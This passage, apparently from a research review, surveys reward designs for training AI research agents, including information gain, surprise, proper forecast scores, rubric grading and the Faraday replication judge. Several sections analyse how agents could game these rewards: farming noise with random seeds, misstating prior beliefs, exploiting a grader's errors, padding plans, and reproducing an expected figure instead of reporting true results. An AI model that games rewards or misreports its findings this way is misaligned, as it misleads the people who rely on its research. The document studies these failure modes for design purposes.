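The test least like the training tasks is NatureBench Lite, which has ten problems in six scientific fields, taken from papers in Nature-family journals. The agent gets the data but not the paper's method, and succeeds if its score at least matches the published one. Using the same scaffold, the trained *Frontis-MA1* model succeeded on seven problems and the untrained model on five. A better scaffold raised the number from two to five without any change to the model, so the scaffold made a larger difference than the training.

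Solving two more problems is weak evidence of a gain. If the trained model solved two problems that the untrained model missed, and missed none that the untrained model solved, a result that favorable would occur by chance a quarter of the time. The model was also trained to imitate stronger models before reinforcement learning, so the gain may not come from outcome rewards.

Among models trained on outcome rewards without prior imitation, the farthest transfer is to new competitions in an unfamiliar scaffold. The best example is SandMLE's 14-billion-parameter model. In the AIRA scaffold, it made valid submissions to all 22 competitions both before and after training, but its medals rose from two to five. That gain can't come from making valid submissions in more competitions, though it could be luck. All of these tests supply the problem and the metric, so they don't test how well a model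 chooses problems.

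## Can an agent be rewarded for informative experiments, whatever their result?

Agents rewarded for good scores have little reason to run an experiment that will probably fail, even if the failure would teach them something. Suppose an agent can choose between method A, which always scores 0.70, and an untried method B, which has a 30% chance of scoring 0.90 and a 70% chance of scoring 0.60. B's expected score is 0.69, so an agent whose reward is the score of each experiment should keep running A.

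But an agent that tests B once can keep the better method. Its final score is 0.90 if B works and A's 0.70 if B doesn't, which averages 0.3 × 0.90 + 0.7 × 0.70 = 0.76. The test raises the expected final score by 0.06, even though B will probably score worse than A.

Expected information gain measures how much an experiment should reduce uncertainty:

$$\mathrm{EIG}(x) = H[p(\theta)] - \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[H[p(\theta \mid y, x)]\big], \qquad H[p] = -\sum_\theta p(\theta)\log_2 p(\theta)$$

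Here $\theta$ is the unknown fact (whether B is the good or the bad version), $x$ is the experiment and $y$ is its result. The entropy $H$ measures uncertainty in bits. *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) traces the measure to a 1956 paper by the statistician Dennis Lindley.

Before the test, the entropy is −0.3 log₂ 0.3 − 0.7 log₂ 0.7 = 0.88 bits. If the test has no noise, its result reduces the entropy to zero, so testing B has an expected gain of 0.88 bits. Running A again has an expected gain of zero. The formula averages over the possible results, so the agent would earn 0.88 whether B succeeded or failed.

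### Which rewards favor the test?

| Reward | Run A again | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the experiment | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Change from the current score | 0 | -0.01 |
| Final score, keeping the better method | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Expected information gain | 0 bits | 0.88 bits |

Rewarding the change in score at each step, as ML-Agent's training does, has the same problem as rewarding the score itself. TTT-Discover's objective gives extra weight to the highest scores, so it could favor B, but it still wouldn't favor an experiment whose only purpose is to explain a result.

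In principle, a reward for the final score of a long campaign already encourages experiments that yield useful information, but it is hard to work out which experiments deserve the credit. Suppose each campaign has 20 experiments, and the 19 besides the test of B make the final score vary with a standard deviation of 0.10. It would take about 32 campaigns that test B and 32 that don't before the 0.06 benefit of testing B was twice its standard error, which is 1,280 experiments to learn that one test was worth running. Ordinary GRPO would also reinforce a successful campaign's wasted experiments.

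*Learning the ARTS of Search for Automated Discovery* reports that rewards for single steps worked better than rewards for longer sequences because they made it clearer which step deserved credit. But under the single-step reward, an experiment that scores below the baseline gets -0.2 regardless of what it reveals. In a similar example from *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026), an agent rewarded for agreement between simulation and experiment might discard a material that does much worse in the laboratory than in simulation, even though the mismatch could help improve the simulation.

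### Paying for information

Researchers have mostly tested information rewards on Twenty Questions, where a player asks questions to identify a hidden target. If 200 animals are equally likely, a question that splits them in half is worth 1 bit. "Is it a horse?" is worth only 0.05 bits, because the answer is almost certainly no.

*BED-LLM* (2025) has a model propose several questions, estimates the information gain of each and asks the one with the highest estimate, without changing the model's weights. Hartmann and colleagues instead used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models, with a reward that combines expected information gain and success in guessing the target. The 7-billion-parameter model's success rate more than doubled, but the 14-billion-parameter model gained only 4.2 percentage points on animals and 1.8 on plants. Deciding when to use information is a separate skill from gathering it,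 and the models rarely made specific guesses, so the researchers had to begin training without the information reward.

In Hartmann and colleagues' method, the model being trained also supplies the beliefs that determine its reward. Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026), in *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, calculate the reward without using the trained model's beliefs. They fixed a list of 200 animals, had GPT-5 estimate how likely each answer would be for each animal, and used the resulting information gain to train a small Gemma model. The trained model solved more games than the untrained one, including games about plants, celebrities and countries, which weren't in its training. It was also about 61 times faster per game than *BED-LLM*, which has to calculate information gain during play.

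If an agent is rewarded for the information a question actually yields, rather than the information it is expected to yield, the reward depends on luck. In the two-method example, a good result for B would earn 1.74 bits and a bad result 0.51 bits. Kriz and colleagues found that rewarding expected information trained better models for every category except celebrities.

They also trained a model whose list contained only mammals, so asking "Is it a mammal?" earned almost no reward. This model did worse than the untrained model when the target wasn't a mammal, and even on mammals it did worse than a model trained with a broader list. This is a serious problem for research agents because nobody can list every explanation for an experimental result, so the true one may be missing.

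Kriz and colleagues trained another model on games about diseases and tested it on MediQ, where a model questions a simulated patient. On 92 cases from specialties outside its training, accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.2%. The gain is only five correct diagnoses, so the evidence of transfer is encouraging but weak.

Information rewards can also help assign credit in long campaigns. In *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for winning a question-asking game and, after each question, for any rise in the probability it gave to the correct answer. Before reinforcement learning, their 4-billion-parameter model won 13.3% of games with new target words. Standard GRPO, which credits whole games, raised this to 24.4%, and adding the per-question reward raised it to 33.7%. However, training collapsed when the per-question reward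 had too much weight. The method also requires the correct answer during training, which a researcher working on an open question doesn't have.

### Paying for surprise

Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *AutoDiscovery*, let an agent choose its own hypotheses about a dataset and rewarded it for results that changed a language model's mind. They ask the model several times whether a hypothesis is true, first without the experiment's result and then with it. The answers give a probability distribution for the model's belief before the result, $P(\theta)$, and after it, $P(\theta \mid \text{result})$. The surprise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, a measure of how much the distribution changed:

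$$\text{surprise} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\theta \mid \text{result}) \,\|\, P(\theta)\big)$$

A result counts as surprising only if the average belief also reaches or crosses 0.5. For example, if 2 of 10 answers were "true" before the experiment and 9 of 10 afterward, the average belief would rise from 0.25 to 0.55, and the result would count.

The reward guides a tree search but does not change the model's weights. With 500 experiments on each of 21 datasets, the search found 5% to 29% more results that were surprising than other search methods did. People with graduate training in science or engineering also found 67% of these results surprising. When the search instead used the model's direct judgment of whether a hypothesis was surprising, the figure was 11%.

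The method asks for the model's initial belief without telling it about earlier discoveries, so the same lesson can earn a reward repeatedly. *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues, 2026) has the model read the most relevant earlier results before stating its belief, and the number of surprises fell by about 37%. Using this corrected surprise as the reward did not alone help the search find more surprises. The total rose by about 31% when the researchers also filtered out hypotheses that earlier results had largely answered and favored ones unlike those already tested.

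### Paying for forecasts or refutations

Another option is to reward an agent for predicting results accurately. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, trained Qwen3-30B-A3B to read experimental results from biology and state the probability that a related hypothesis is true. The reward is 1 minus the forecast's Brier score (its squared error). This scoring rule is strictly proper, so an honest forecast has the highest expected reward. If B has a 30% chance of being good, forecasting 30% earns 0.79 on average and forecasting 50% earns 0.75.

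The agent could exploit this reward if it also chose which experiments to forecast. It could keep running A, predict 0.70 every time and earn the maximum reward of 1. A developer could instead fix the question ("Is B better than A?") and reward only the agent's final forecast. Without a test, the best forecast would earn 0.79 on average. After a noiseless test, it would earn 1, so the agent would have a reason to run the test and report its conclusion honestly.

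Igoe and colleagues' training made the model's forecasts much more accurate but didn't teach it to choose experiments. They gave it a hypothesis and 16 experiments whose results were hidden. When they asked it to pick one, it did no better than other models. When they used the trained models to calculate each experiment's expected information gain, the first experiment chosen this way gained 0.155 bits, compared with at most 0.062 for any model that picked directly. They measured these gains with a model from the same trained family, which may have favored their method.

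An agent could also be rewarded for refuting hypotheses. The system in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (2025) designs experiments that could refute a null hypothesis, such as "this gene has no effect on the disease". It converts their results to e-values, numbers that average at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true, and multiplies them to measure the evidence so far. If the null hypothesis is true, this product has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so an agent is unlikely to produce strong evidence against it just by running more tests. The system doesn't train the agent's weights. Rewarding refutations in training could encourage an agent to pick hypotheses that are easy to refute, such as the claim that the learning rate has no effect on the loss.

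None of these studies trained an agent on its own machine learning experiments. Training with rewards for information improved question-asking, and training with the forecast reward improved judgments about existing biological results. It is still unclear whether either reward would produce a better machine learning researcher.

### Noise, false beliefs and useless facts

An agent rewarded for unpredictable results can keep earning the reward from random noise. For example, it could train the same network repeatedly with a new random seed each time, because it can't predict the last digits of the loss. Expected information gain avoids this problem if the calculation includes the noise. Suppose the test of B gives the wrong answer 20% of the time. Its expected gain falls from 0.88 bits to 0.24. If the result is favorable, repeating the test has an expected gain of another 0.26 bits, so the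 reward can encourage replication, which a score-based reward doesn't.

An agent that overlooked the noise would still value the test at 0.88 bits. Current models do tend to overreact to evidence, as did every model that Igoe and colleagues tested. When answering without written reasoning, the untrained Qwen3 model changed its beliefs about eight times as much as the outcomes justified. Training on forecasts almost eliminated the overreaction in this setting.

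False statements of belief are harder to prevent. Suppose an agent is already 90% sure that B is better, and it is rewarded for how much its stated belief changes. It could claim to be only 10% sure, run the test and earn a large reward for appearing to change its mind. Taking beliefs from a separate, fixed model prevents this, but the agent could still learn to exploit that model's mistakes, as LM2LM's proposer did with its predictor. The final-forecast reward above doesn't use the agent's initial belief, so the agent would gain nothing by misstating it.

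An experiment can be useless even if its result is noiseless and honestly reported. Suppose B would score either 0.68 or 0.60, again with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. Testing B would still yield 0.88 bits, but the agent would keep A either way. *CrashGym* (2026), which tests agents on experiments in simulated market crashes, states, "The value of an experiment is the decision it changes." By that measure, this test is worth 0, compared with 0.06 for the original.

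Rewarding information is easier to justify when the agent doesn't yet know what it will need. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) shows mathematically that seeking information brings no advantage when the goal is fixed, and can reduce the total reward. It can help when the goal is chosen after the agent has collected its data. A Kaggle competition resembles the fixed-goal case, while a research group that will reuse its findings in later projects is closer to the case where the goal is chosen later.

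Some evidence from trained agents supports this. In *Learning What to Investigate Next* (2026), training made a model more likely to run tests that could separate competing explanations. This tendency helped when a test's answer improved the final result, but did harm when, for example, the agent kept collecting data after it had settled the main question.

The reward can also account for an experiment's cost. *Designing Informative Actions* (2026) scores an agent's experimental designs by information gain divided by cost, and gives zero to any design that exceeds the budget. If the noiseless test of B took ten GPU-hours and the noisy one took one GPU-hour, the noisy test would yield nearly three times as much information per hour. *Experimental Experience Modeling for Autonomous Research* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea without information rewards, by having agents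 run a cheap pilot experiment when records of past experiments can't settle a decision.

### Grading the plan

Developers can avoid measuring beliefs by rewarding good research practice. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-30B-A3B to write research plans that nobody carries out during training. For each of thousands of published papers, a language model extracts the research goal and writes a rubric, a list of features that a good plan should have. Another model selects the ten best items. The agent sees only the goal. A frozen copy of the original Qwen model grades its plan against the rubric. An item counts as satisfied only if the relevant part of the plan violates none of seven general guidelines, such as having no overlooked flaws. A plan that satisfies seven of the ten items gets a reward of 0.7, minus a penalty if it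 exceeds a length limit. Goel and colleagues added the limit because plans grew much longer in early training, which gave them more chances to satisfy the rubric.

Machine learning experts preferred the trained model's plans to the original model's for 70% of goals. The conference version of *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* also reports that experts preferred the trained model's plans to Grok-4-Thinking's for 59.6% of goals. The rubric reward can credit a plan for including a control experiment, regardless of how the experiment would turn out. But the experts, like the grader, judged plans that nobody had tested, and Si, Hashimoto and Yang found that such judgments predict results poorly. A rubric drawn from one paper may also penalize a good plan that takes a different approach.

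### Grading a replication

In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) trained an agent called Faraday that runs experiments. Faraday reads a paper with one results figure removed, then has one hour to reproduce the figure using a seventh of an H200 GPU. Its 27-billion-parameter model directs a stronger coding agent, which used GPT-5.5 in the final stage of Faraday's training and in the tests.

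Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 served as the comparison agents, while Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a rubric for each task without seeing the missing figure. A judge using GPT-5.5 then inspected the code, the record of the work and the original figure. It gave a score from 0 to 1 for each of five qualities:

- resemblance to the original figure
- support for the paper's claim
- faithfulness to the paper's experiment
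- use of the available computing time
- scientific integrity

The reward is the average of the five scores, each averaged over three separate judgments. If those averages were 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9, the reward would be 0.7.

The judge also estimates how much each turn contributed, which addresses the credit problem. Suppose an attempt has two turns of equal length and the judge gives one three times as much credit as the other. Training multiplies the advantage by 1.5 for the more useful turn and by 0.5 for the other, so the average advantage stays the same.

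Faraday outscored both comparison agents on 73% of the machine learning tasks, which it had trained on, and on 60% of 68 held-out tasks about AI for science. It also showed better research habits in some runs. When replicating a figure about how more data improves predictions for new materials, it repeated each experiment five times and reported the variation, while the best GPT-5.5 run used a single random seed.

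The same judge supplied the training reward and the test scores, so Faraday may have partly learned the judge's preferences. On tasks chosen because two versions of the judge disagreed, the judge ranked about 60% of pairs of attempts the same way as human experts, while two experts agreed with each other on about 65%. In a separate study of 41 Faraday attempts that the judge had rated well above the competition, experts preferred Faraday to both other agents in 29. Those attempts were not a random sample, so they don't show which agent people would prefer overall.

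The reward also depends partly on the result. A careful replication of a false claim should contradict the claim, but the replication would then lose points on two of the five scores, resemblance and support. Falck and colleagues chose well-known papers, so this may have happened rarely in training. On less reliable papers, the same reward could encourage an agent to reproduce the expected figure instead of reporting what it found.
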